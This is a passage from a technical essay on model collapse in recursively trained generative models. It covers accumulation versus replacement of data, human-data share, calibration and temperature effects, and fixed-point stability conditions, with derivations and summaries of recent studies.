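$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] \to \sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2] \to \sigma_0^2\left(1 - \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}\right).$$

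With $n=100$, the variance settles at 98.4% of its original value and the squared error of the mean at 1.64% of the original variance. The first model's error is 1%, so the factor is again close to $\pi^2/6$. (These formulas correspond to dividing by the sample size when estimating the variance. The unbiased estimate loses slightly less.)

The average variance stays level under both replacement and accumulation, so an average near 100% of the true variance is little evidence of stability by itself. The important difference is that fluctuations within a run shrink under accumulation. A typical run with $n=100$ ends with a variance within about 18% of the true one, and most of that uncertainty comes from the human sample.

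The second setting is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds up the bumps. Sampling from the estimate means picking a data point and adding noise, so each round blurs the data a little more. On four artificial datasets with shapes such as circles and moons, the loss on real data rose quickly under replacement and stayed fairly stable under accumulation. Accumulation sometimes gave a lower loss than training on the original data alone, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. With the simplest choice of bump width, the loss can still grow without limit under accumulation, though very slowly, as one would expect if blur increases with the number of copies.

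For the third setting, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, a dataset of instructions and answers. Each round contributed about 12,500 examples. Loss on the original data rose when synthetic answers replaced the old ones, but not when they were added to the old ones.

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute each round, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested accumulate-subsample, which keeps the training set at a constant size. They added linear regression and language model training on TinyStories to the three original settings. In all five settings, the loss was between those of the other two regimes. It usually levelled off, though at a higher value than under full accumulation.

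For a Gaussian of known width, the calculated squared error of the mean settles at about 2.9 times the first model's under the fixed budget, compared with 1.64 times under full accumulation. By round 100, a training set of 100 examples contains one human example on average. The loop remains stable because most of the other 99 are only a few copies away from human data.

### When a small synthetic share is too much

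*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the seemingly opposite result that even if only one training example in 1,000 is synthetic, larger and larger training sets can stop improving the model.

The reason is easiest to see in linear regression again. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels follows a wrong rule $w^* + \delta$ and the rest follow $w^*$. With enough data, a fit to the mixture approaches $w^* + p\,\delta$. When the number of examples $n$ is large compared with $d$, the test error is roughly

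$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

where $c^2$ is the squared error of the wrong rule. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second stays.

When $d=100$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $c^2=1$, a mixture with 1% synthetic data has a permanent error of 0.0001. The error from limited data falls to the same size at $n$ = 1 million. With 0.1% synthetic data, the permanent error is 0.000001, and the error from limited data reaches that size at $n$ = 100 million. Beyond these sample sizes, more data of the same mixture hardly reduces the total error.

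Dohmatob and colleagues define collapse as a change in the scaling law, so a curve that flattens counts as collapse even if it flattens at a very low error. They compare against a training set of only real examples, which is a demanding baseline because it assumes that the developer could have obtained human data instead of the synthetic part. If the alternative is to train on only the 99% that is real, then in the same example the synthetic 1% helps slightly below about 10,000 training examples and does harm above that number.

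Accumulating model output also does worse than collecting the same amount of human data. With $T=1{,}000$, $d=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, ten accumulated batches give an error of 0.17, while 10,000 human examples would give 0.010. The loss stays bounded, but the nine model-generated batches made the model worse, whereas nine more human batches would have cut its error by about nine tenths.

The two analyses also make different assumptions about where synthetic errors come from. In the regression by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the generator is wrong only because it learned from a finite sample, so a larger $T$ makes its labels more accurate and lowers the error in every round. Dohmatob and colleagues treat the quality of the synthetic data as fixed, so $c^2$ does not change as the dataset grows. Their assumption suits errors that more data would not fix, such as the loss of variety from low-temperature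 sampling. A real language model has both kinds of error, and neither theorem gives their proportions.

### A constant share and the limit of diffusion models

In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) work out where a loop with a recurring bias ends up. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise gradually. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, at a small time $t_0$ before all the noise is gone. The output is therefore slightly blurred even if the model has learned perfectly, and the next model learns the blur as part of the data.

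In each round, a share $\alpha$ of the training data comes fresh from the real distribution and the rest comes from the latest model. Write $\mathcal{U}_t$ for the blur that accumulates over time $t$, and $P_0$ again for the real distribution. Khelifa and colleagues prove that, without any other errors, the loop converges to exactly one distribution:

$$p_\infty = \sum_{j\ge 1} w_j\;\mathcal{U}_{j t_0} P_0, \qquad w_j = \alpha(1-\alpha)^{j-1}.$$

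A fraction $\alpha$ of the final output has gone through the blur once, a fraction $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ twice, and so on, with an average of $1/\alpha$ passes. For example, suppose the data form two equal clusters around $-0.95$ and $+0.95$, each with variance 0.1, and $t_0 = 0.01$. The clusters remain distinguishable for up to 58 passes. The share of the output that has gone through more than 58 passes is 0.2% with 10% fresh data and 56% with 1% fresh data.

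As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the limit approaches pure Gaussian noise, whereas the Gaussian loop in the replace regime shrank to a point. Fine structure is lost first, because repeated blurring weakens it much more than broad features such as the mean. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by at most $\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e^{-t_0/2}$. In the example with 10% fresh data, this factor halves the distance about every 12 rounds.

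The sample size does not appear in the formula, because the theorem assumes perfect learning from unlimited data. More human data at the same share would not improve the result, but a better algorithm would. Khelifa and colleagues prove that if developers stop later in each generation, so that $t_0$ tends to zero, the blur eventually stops compounding. With imperfect learning, the loop stays within a bounded distance of the ideal limit. They support the theory with experiments on Gaussian mixtures and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

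### One human example in every round

In June 2026, the news article *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reported that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent the decline. The French article *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?*, from the same month, reported that a single human example in a large amount of artificial data is enough, and attributed this to a study of exponential families in *Physical Review Letters*. The description fits *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025).

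An exponential family is a set of distributions of the form

$$f(s\mid\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(\sum_a \theta_a\phi_a(s)\Big),$$

where the $\phi_a$ are fixed functions of the data, the $\theta_a$ are adjustable parameters and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Coin flips, bell curves and simple tables of probabilities all belong to such families. In every round, the next model learns from $M$ samples of the current model and $m$ examples from an outside distribution $q$, which may be the human one.

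With $m=0$ and maximum likelihood, the expected average of each $\phi_a$ in the next round equals its present average. A bounded quantity with this property must eventually stop fluctuating, which here happens only when every sample has the same value of $\phi_a$. With outside examples, the parameters can keep fluctuating around a sensible value. For large $M$, Jangjoo and colleagues derive their long-run distribution:

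$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\big(-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,f_\theta)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly the model predicts data from $q$. Collapse does not occur if these values can be scaled to add up to one, and in some models $m=1$ is enough. The formula does not contain $M$, the number of synthetic examples, so that single example prevents collapse however many synthetic ones there are. Jangjoo and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with ten binary variables, 50 synthetic samples per round and ten million rounds.

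The outside example has to enter the training set in every round. An example added once under replacement would be gone after that round. And avoiding collapse in this sense does not make the model accurate. For the toy model of "She opened the", the formula gives a beta distribution for each continuation's probability, with the following results when $M$ is large:

| New human sentences per round | Typical error in the probability of "door" (true value 0.70) | Chance that the model gives "piano" (true value 0.01) less than 0.0001 |
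|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.02% |

With one human sentence per round, the model never permanently stops producing sentences about people opening pianos. But most of the time, it would write such a sentence less than once in 10,000 attempts. The model reliably keeps a rare case only if the human data include it fairly often.

The effect is also slow. With a million synthetic examples and one human example per round, the human data would take about 700,000 rounds to halve an error. Collapse from sampling noise is similarly slow at that size, so the human examples would make almost no difference over the first 20 rounds.

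Jangjoo and colleagues also find that regularisation, a penalty that favours certain parameter values, can prevent collapse without any outside data. It worked for the binary variables but failed in an example with counts, where adding one outside data point per round did prevent collapse. Even when regularisation works, it keeps the loop near the assumptions built into the penalty, which may have little to do with what people write. They acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes. According to the French article, tests on large commercial models are still to come.

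### Amount, share and newness

"A small amount of human data" can mean few examples, a small share of the training set, or old examples that the developer reuses. We can separate these meanings exactly in the simplest case, where the model learns only the mean of a Gaussian with known variance 1. Suppose every training set has $N$ examples, of which $m$ are human and the rest, a much larger number, are samples from the latest model.

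| Human data in each round | Long-run squared error of the mean | Rounds until an old error halves |
|---|---|---|
| The same $m$ examples | $1.5/m$ | $0.69\,N/m$ |
| $m$ new examples | $0.5/m$ | $0.69\,N/m$ |

The long-run error depends on the amount of human data $m$, while the share $m/N$ affects only how fast the loop reaches that error. With ten new human examples per round, the squared error settles at 0.05 whether $N$ is 1,000 or a million, but an existing error takes 69 rounds to halve when $N$ is 1,000 and 69,000 rounds when $N$ is a million. Using new human examples each round, rather than reusing the same ones, cuts the final error to a third because the peculiarities of one sample aren't repeated in every training set.

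This holds for random errors. For a recurring bias, the total was $b/h$, which depends on the share of human data but not the amount, and the diffusion result is similar. So a developer worried about sampling noise should consider the number of human examples, while one worried about a systematic flaw in the generator should consider their share.

Kazdan and colleagues compared how the number of real examples and their share of the training data affect a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on HelpSteer2, had it write 100,000 answers, and kept the 55,000 that were short enough. They then trained models on mixtures of these answers and between 128 and 12,000 real examples. A measure based on the number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and one based on their share explained 34%. Both contributed significantly. The percentages depend on how the researchers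 transformed the two quantities. The experiment also covers only one round of synthetic data, so it doesn't show which matters more over many generations.

With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones lowered the loss, and the best number to add was around 1,024. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and removing all of it could help more than doubling the real data. The regression with a fixed synthetic error suggests such a threshold, though its position will depend on the model and the task.

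A developer can also give human examples more weight than synthetic ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that this works substantially better than simply pooling the data, and that the best weight has a connection to the golden ratio when each round adds equal numbers of new human and synthetic examples. For a mean, the calculation is short. Let $V$ be the model's long-run squared error, in units of the error from one human batch. The human batch then has error 1 and the synthetic batch has error $V+1$, since it inherits the previous model's error and adds its own sampling noise. The best weight on the human data is $(V+1)/(V+2)$, and the combined error is also $(V+1)/(V+2)$. Setting this equal to $V$ gives

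$$V^2 + V = 1, \qquad V = \frac{\sqrt5-1}{2} \approx 0.618.$$

The human half of the data should therefore get 61.8% of the weight. That weighting gives an error of 0.618, compared with 0.667 for equal weights and 1 for the newest human batch alone. The gain over equal weights is modest in this case, and it requires knowing which examples people wrote. Developers who collect unlabelled web pages often don't know this.

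New human data also keep the model up to date, an advantage that these calculations leave out because they all assume that the human distribution stays the same. But people adopt new words, write new software and report new events. A loop that reuses human text from 2021 could remain stable and still have no way to learn what happened in 2026.

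## Learners that reproduce the proportions in their data

When human data make up a constant share $h$ of each training set, a recurring error $b$ settles at $b/h$. A developer can lower this limit by collecting more human data or by choosing a learner with a smaller $b$. Taori and Hashimoto describe such a learner for the case where the error is a shift in proportions. They track one statistic of the data, such as the share of people labeled as nurses, and study how far it can move once a model supplies some of the labels.

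### Images that the model cannot tell apart

In one of their examples, the model can't tell the images in a set apart, and human annotators labeled two thirds of the people in them as nurses. If the rest are labeled as doctors, a model trained to maximize accuracy will answer "nurse" every time and be right 67% of the time. A model that randomly answers "nurse" two thirds of the time and "doctor" otherwise will be right in $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$ of cases, or 56%.

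Now let people label half of all new images and the model the other half. If the model always picks the likelier label, the share of nurses in each new batch is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac56.$$

The next model is trained on an even higher share of nurses and gives the same answer, so the share of nurses in the dataset rises towards five sixths. If the dataset starts with 1,000 human-labelled images and each round adds 100 human and 100 model labels, the share is 75% after five rounds and 80% after twenty. With the less accurate model, which answers at random, each new batch contains two thirds nurses on average, so the share stays about the same.

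Taori and Hashimoto call the property that protects the second model consistent calibration. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label in the training data and $\hat y$ the model's label. Let $\phi$ be the statistic of interest, here 1 for "nurse" and 0 for anything else. A learning algorithm is consistently calibrated with error $\delta_n$ if, after training on $n$ examples,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]\,\big| \le \delta_n.$$

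The bound has to hold for every mixture of human and model labels that the learner may be trained on in the loop, because a learner that is faithful only to the original labels could still go wrong later. In the published version of their article, Taori and Hashimoto use "faithfulness" instead of "calibration". "Faithfulness" is perhaps the better name, because the definition compares the model's output with its training data, whether or not those data are true.

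Calibration is a modest requirement. A model that ignored the images and assigned the label "nurse" at random, at the same rate as in its training data, would meet it perfectly. A learner can also be calibrated for the share of nurses while drifting in some other statistic that nobody checked.

### How far the loop can amplify an error

Suppose each round adds $m$ human and $k$ model-labelled examples to everything collected so far. The feedback stability theorem states that the statistic in the model's output never moves further from its human value than

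$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the calibration error at the size of the initial dataset, provided that the error does not grow as data are added. The factor is $1/h$, with $h$ now the human share of the newly added data.

| Human share of new data | Factor | Largest drift if the calibration error is 2 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 points |
| 20% | 5 | 10 points |
| 5% | 20 | 40 points |

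The number of rounds does not appear in the bound, which is why Taori and Hashimoto can call the loop stable. The proof idea is short if we ignore chance variation within batches. Let $d$ be the distance that the statistic has moved in the accumulated dataset. A model trained on this dataset adds at most $\delta$, so its labels are off by at most $d+\delta$. The new human labels are not off at all. The new batch as a whole is therefore off by at most

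$$\frac{k}{m+k}\,(d+\delta).$$

If $d$ is at most $k\delta/m$, so is this expression. The dataset starts at $d=0$, and averaging in batches that are off by at most $k\delta/m$ keeps $d$ at or below that value. The model's output is then off by at most $k\delta/m + \delta$, which is the bound in the theorem.

Drift cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so the theorem limits it only if $\delta$ is smaller than the human share. With 5% human data, a learner whose proportions are off by 5 points gets no guarantee. In the nurse example, the calibration error is a third at the start, and the theorem's limit on drift is two thirds. The output actually moves by one third, from 67% to 100%, the highest possible value.

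### When the model writes the inputs too

In this set-up the model supplies only the labels, and the photographs keep coming from the same source. This is a narrow case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it later receives. A language model that writes whole documents generates the equivalent of the photographs as well as the labels.

Suppose half the biographies in a collection are of nurses and half are of surgeons. "She" is the right pronoun in 90% of the nurses' biographies and 30% of the surgeons', so 60% of all biographies use "she". A model that reproduces both rates exactly, but writes about nurses 70% of the time, will use "she" in 72% of its biographies. The share using "she" rises by 12 percentage points in one round, even though the model's calibration error for pronouns given the occupation is zero.

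The theorem applies again if we treat the whole text as the label and leave the input blank, because the input then can't change and the same proof works. But the calibration error then includes errors in the model's choice of subject as well as in what it writes about that subject, and small errors in many choices may add up.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examined such a loop using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies. Models generated synthetic biographies for further rounds of pretraining. Demographic disparities grew even when perplexity improved, and they grew most when models repeatedly trained on their own output. Either a drift in what the biographies were about or a drift in the link between gender and occupation would explain this.

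### Image labels, gender and generated text

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop in three settings and tracked a different bias in each. In image classification, they used CIFAR photographs and tracked the proportions of the labels. In visual role labelling, where a model describes the activity in a picture and who is performing it, they tracked the gender the model assigned. In the third setting, a language model continued prompts, and they measured how often the text was toxic or repetitive.

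In all three experiments, models whose outputs behaved more like samples from their training data were better calibrated, and their bias grew less. In the language experiment, the developer can make the same network a faithful or an unfaithful learner by changing the decoding method, without changing the model's parameters. Random sampling keeps rare continuations at roughly their learned rate. Beam search looks for the most probable text, which is equivalent to always answering "nurse".

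A classifier has no such switch, since it normally outputs its top label. Taori and Hashimoto propose letting it overfit. A network that has memorised every training label, including those that nothing in the image could predict, tends to give a new image the label of the most similar memorised image. If two thirds of those similar images are labelled "nurse", two thirds of the new labels will be too, so the network reproduces the proportions without any random sampling. This lowers accuracy, as in the nurse example, where it fell from 67% to 56%.

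*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compares decoding methods on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. As in the OPT-125M experiment, each model learns from its predecessor's continuations of Wikipedia passages. The table gives perplexity on human text (lower is better).

| Decoding method | GPT-2, generation 0 | GPT-2, generation 9 | SmolLM2, generation 0 | SmolLM2, generation 9 |
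|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29.3 | 78.1 | 13.4 | 88.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 | 44.6 | 13.4 | 23.7 |
| 50 likeliest tokens only | 29.3 | 48.4 | 13.4 | 19.0 |
| Pure sampling | 29.3 | 58.6 | 13.4 | 14.8 |

The SmolLM2 results fit the theory. Pure sampling did almost no damage over nine generations, while beam search made perplexity more than six times as high. This strengthens the suspicion that beam search caused much of the decline in the OPT-125M experiment.

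GPT-2 fits this pattern only partly. Beam search was again much worse than sampling, but pure sampling was worse than the methods that favour likely tokens, and a score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. This is probably because GPT-2 gives too much total probability to tokens that make no sense in context. Pure sampling draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities, so these errors enter the next model's training data. A developer can't get consistent calibration from the decoding method alone, because it depends on the whole procedure from training data to output.

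### Where each temperature leads

Temperature 0.9 looks like a mild setting, but in Drayson and colleagues' experiment it led to the most repetitive text of any random method. The reason is that the loop applies it again in each generation. Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a learner matches its training data exactly, and the data contain two possible continuations with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Sampling at $T=0.5$ squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the likelier continuation makes up $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or 84.5%, of the output. Under the replace regime, the next model learns this 84.5% probability and produces the likelier continuation 96.7% of the time. After a third round, that share is 99.9%. At $T=0.9$ it grows more slowly, reaching 92% after ten rounds.

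In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove results about the loop's long-run behavior when the old data stay in the training set. Their model has a finite set of possible outputs, each new sample is added to the dataset, and the learner fits the accumulated data to within a small error.

Below temperature 1, most outputs eventually become very rare, and variety disappears more completely when each model fits its data better. If the learner's error is negligible, a single output takes over from almost every starting point. Above temperature 1, the loop flattens the distribution. Some outputs may get stuck near zero, and the rest become equally likely. At $T=2$ under replacement, for example, the 70% option would go to 60% and then 55%.

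When a learner reproduces the proportions in its data, the expected proportions stay the same and the total random drift is finite. If the learner fits perfectly, the process is a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. Starting from 100 human examples with a 70/30 split, the final share typically ends up within about 4.6 percentage points of 70%. With 10,000 examples, it is within about half a point. But Marchi and colleagues compare this case to a marginally stable system in control theory. Nothing pulls the proportions back after they move, so any small error that keeps recurring in the same direction can shift them far from where they started.

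Accumulation does buy a lot of time. For the 70/30 choice at $T=0.5$, if synthetic data arrive in small batches, the dataset has to grow by a factor of

$$\frac{0.21}{0.4}\cdot\frac{2p-1}{p(1-p)}$$

before the likelier option makes up a share $p$ of it. That means tenfold growth to reach 95% and more than fiftyfold growth to reach 99%. Each further step takes more data than the one before, which is perhaps why short experiments with accumulation look so reassuring.

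Fresh human data change the end point. The next table gives the 70% option's share of the model's output after very many rounds, and the limit from the feedback stability theorem. I use 2.4 percentage points as the calibration error because that is the most that sampling at temperature 0.9 shifts the proportions of a two-way choice in one round.

| Human share of new data | Theorem's limit, $T=0.9$ | Output, $T=0.9$ | Output, $T=0.5$ |
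|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.7% | 74.1% | 96.0% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 81.7% | 99.5% |
| 5% | none | 96.4% | over 99.9% |

At the two larger shares of human data, the outcome is very close to the theorem's limit, so the bound does not just reflect a cautious proof. With 5% human data, a mild preference for likely text almost eliminates the alternative. Marchi and colleagues likewise note that their results still hold if a limited amount of external data enters at each step.

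In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) tested how temperature affects accumulating loops. They trained a small recurrent language model on three novels by Agatha Christie and Anthony Trollope and kept adding its output to the training data. At $T=1$, the loss on other books rose by 0.000096 per generation. At $T=0.7$, it rose by 0.0087, about 90 times as fast. Much of the research that found accumulation safe in language models used temperature 1, which Benati and colleagues say is almost never used in practice.

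They propose adding a training term based on samples that the model draws from itself at a temperature above 1, to offset the sharpening. In a chain with ten states, this stopped the drift over 5,000 generations, but the chain settled on slightly wrong proportions and moved between states too quickly. With GPT-2, which generated at $T=0.8$, the extra term only slowed the damage. After 15 generations, perplexity was about 980 with the term and 1,960 without it, too high for either model to be useful.

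### Whether deployed language models are faithful samplers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model should be fairly well calibrated after pretraining alone. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. If there are two possible answers, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the model's average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should make the adjustment whenever it is easy to learn.

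Nakkiran and colleagues checked this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group was correct. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Models that reasoned step by step before answering were poorly calibrated in mathematics, probably because a model can't predict the answer its reasoning will produce. Preference tuning also made calibration worse. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version fine-tuned on example conversations was still reasonably well calibrated, but the version that was then preference-tuned was much worse.

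Deployed chatbots have nearly all had such tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the resulting loss of variety to the people who rate the answers, because they tend to prefer familiar text. It is easy to see how this could act like a low temperature. Many tuning methods maximise a reward $r$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $p$. The best solution is proportional to $p\,e^{r/\beta}$. If familiarity contributes $\alpha\log p$ to the reward, the tuned model contains the factor

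$$p^{\,1+\alpha/\beta},$$

which is the original model at temperature $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha=\beta$ the temperature is 0.5, before anyone has touched the decoding settings. If the developer then samples at 0.6, the combined temperature is 0.3, and a 70/30 choice becomes 94/6 in a single round.

Several experiments from 2026 measure the loss directly by asking models to draw from a distribution described in the prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the numbers, it switched to B. On some tasks, the gap between its top two options was so large that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting was 2.

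They also compared base models with their tuned versions on five such tasks. The table gives the average total variation distance from the requested distribution.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For OLMo 2, whose developers published every intermediate version, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More pretraining on code did not make Qwen2.5 worse. The increase after training on conversations seems surprising given Nakkiran and colleagues' result, since that stage minimises the same loss as pretraining. I suspect the models are reproducing the proportions in the new data, which usually contain one good answer per prompt.

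Newer and larger models had the same problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three models from Google's Gemini 3 series to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. If the models chose evenly, an attacker who always targeted the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Against these models, the attacker succeeded between 97% and 99.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues also measured the probabilities that Qwen3-8B assigned to each digit when asked for a random one. The base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%, and the tuned version gave one digit 66%. No reasonable decoding setting fixed this. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that 10 of 11 models failed every test in which they had to produce each sample separately.

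All of these tests measure something slightly different from what the theorem requires. A model could be very bad at following an instruction to be random and still write about nurses and doctors in the same proportions as its training data. One result from the dice study is closer to ordinary writing. When models had to generate text in which people's heights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the actual standard deviation was between about 1 and 6 cm. Even 6 cm corresponds to sampling the intended curve at a temperature of 0.36. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the stylistic range of human texts. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models also did better than aligned models at creative writing when originality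 was the aim.

Millions of people ask models different questions in different words, which can make up for some of the lack of variety in each answer. In a survey experiment by Jang and colleagues, however, varying the prompts recovered only a small part of the human variation. They gave GPT-4o 100 personas that differed in age, income, education and other traits, and had each answer 100 opinion questions from real surveys. The combined answers were still at a distance of 0.46 from those of the American public. In repeated calls, 57% of the pairs of persona and question they tested produced the same answer all 50 times. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduced the distance by about a fifth.

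The software that runs a model can also distort the sampling. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, gives every request in a batch the same random draws if the user sets one seed for the batch. If that seed stays fixed, the draws also repeat in every generation of a training loop. Two models trained under these conditions quickly lost much of their lexical variety. They kept nearly all of it through three generations when each request had its own seed or the shared seed changed. After three generations with the fixed seed, one model still opened 46% of its texts with the same phrase when sampled correctly. Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of a peer-reviewed experiment on model collapse, so some of the decline reported there may come from a configuration error.

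### Getting faithful samples from a tuned model

Tuned models can often describe proportions that they fail to reproduce in separate draws. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down the whole distribution in a single answer, its average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for separate draws. On the survey questions, describing the public's answers gave a distance of 0.22 instead of 0.46. A developer who needs synthetic data with given proportions can therefore get the probabilities from the model and draw the samples with an ordinary random number generator.

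Retraining can also repair some of the damage. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with a small Qwen2.5 model that gave heads a probability of 68% when told to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. The best method without retraining removed only 19% of the model's sampling error. They then had the model produce groups of answers and rewarded each answer according to how much rarer it was in the group than it should have been. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads fell to 4%, which was still eight times the target.

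*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on simple mathematical distributions substantially improved calibration in 12 models from four families. Some of the improvement carried over to natural-language requests that stated no distribution. This transfer matters most for the training loop, because nobody can specify in a prompt the proportions of everything people write about. A base model sampled at temperature 1 is still the more obvious source of data to replace human text, as long as its probabilities are good enough.

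## Learners that return to a fixed point after an error

A learner that reproduces the proportions in its data also reproduces any error in those data. The loop is stable, in the sense Bertrand and colleagues use, if each round of training shrinks that error, for example from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If each round instead enlarges it, for example from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.25, even a tiny error eventually ruins the model.

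### Fixed points, Jacobians and contraction

One round of the loop is a function $G$ that maps one model's parameters to the next model's, $\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t)$. A fixed point is a model $\theta^*$ with $G(\theta^*) = \theta^*$, so retraining it on its own output mix leaves it unchanged. Near a fixed point, the Jacobian of $G$, its matrix of derivatives, maps a small deviation before a round to the deviation after it. With one parameter, the Jacobian is a single number, the factor by which the deviation grows or shrinks. $G$ is a contraction if every round brings any two models closer together by at least a constant factor. Repeated training then leads to the same fixed point from any start.

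For a Gaussian with known width, we can calculate the factor exactly. Suppose each round trains on a fixed set of human data with mean $\mu^*$ and on $\lambda$ synthetic examples per human one, with so many examples that sampling noise disappears. The new mean is a weighted average:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{\mu^* + \lambda\mu_t}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \mu_{t+1}-\mu^* = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(\mu_t-\mu^*).$$

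The factor $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ is the synthetic share of the training set. It is below 1 for every finite $\lambda$ and reaches 1 only when there are no human data. In that case, every mean is a fixed point, and an error stays the same size.

### The stability theorem and the two-thirds condition

For more general models, let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that would maximise the likelihood of unlimited human data. Bertrand and colleagues prove that $\theta^*$ is a fixed point for every $\lambda$. Human data favour it by definition, and no other model predicts its output better than it does itself. Their first theorem then gives a condition under which the loop returns to this point. If

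$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac12,$$

there is some distance $\delta > 0$ such that a loop starting within $\delta$ of $\theta^*$ converges to it, with an error that shrinks in the long run by a factor of about

$$\frac{\lambda(\alpha+\varepsilon L)}{\alpha-\lambda(\alpha+\varepsilon L)} < 1$$

or less per round. The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\varepsilon$ is the Wasserstein distance between the human distribution and the output of $\theta^*$. It measures the error that remains with unlimited data because the model class is too limited.
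- $\alpha$ is the minimum curvature of the average log-likelihood at $\theta^*$. If it is large, the fit to human data gets worse quickly as the parameters move away in any direction.
- $L$ limits how much this curvature can differ between examples. Moving an example by one unit changes the curvature of its log-probability by at most $L$.

The ratio $L\varepsilon/\alpha$ limits how far the curvature on synthetic data can be from the curvature on human data. If the best model is perfect, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the condition becomes $\lambda < 1/2$, so more than two thirds of the training data must be human. If $L\varepsilon/\alpha = 1$, the human share must exceed 80%.

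That would be a very demanding requirement for anyone training on web data. But the Gaussian mean, for which $\varepsilon$ can be exactly 0, doesn't need it:

| Human share | $\lambda$ | Actual factor | Theorem's bound | Rounds until an error halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | under 1 |
| 67% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 (no guarantee) | under 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | none | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | none | 6.6 |
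| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | none | 69 |

The gap comes from one step in the proof. For $\lambda<1$, the actual factor is an alternating series,

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} = \lambda - \lambda^2 + \lambda^3 - \dots$$

To get a bound that holds for matrices, the proof adds the sizes of the terms and ignores their signs. This gives $\lambda + \lambda^2 + \lambda^3 + \dots = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1/2$ this sum is 1, while the true sum, with signs, is 1/3.

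Bertrand and colleagues also derive an exact expression for the Jacobian, and this leads to a stronger conclusion than their bound. With one parameter, the factor is

$$\frac{\lambda s}{r+\lambda s},$$

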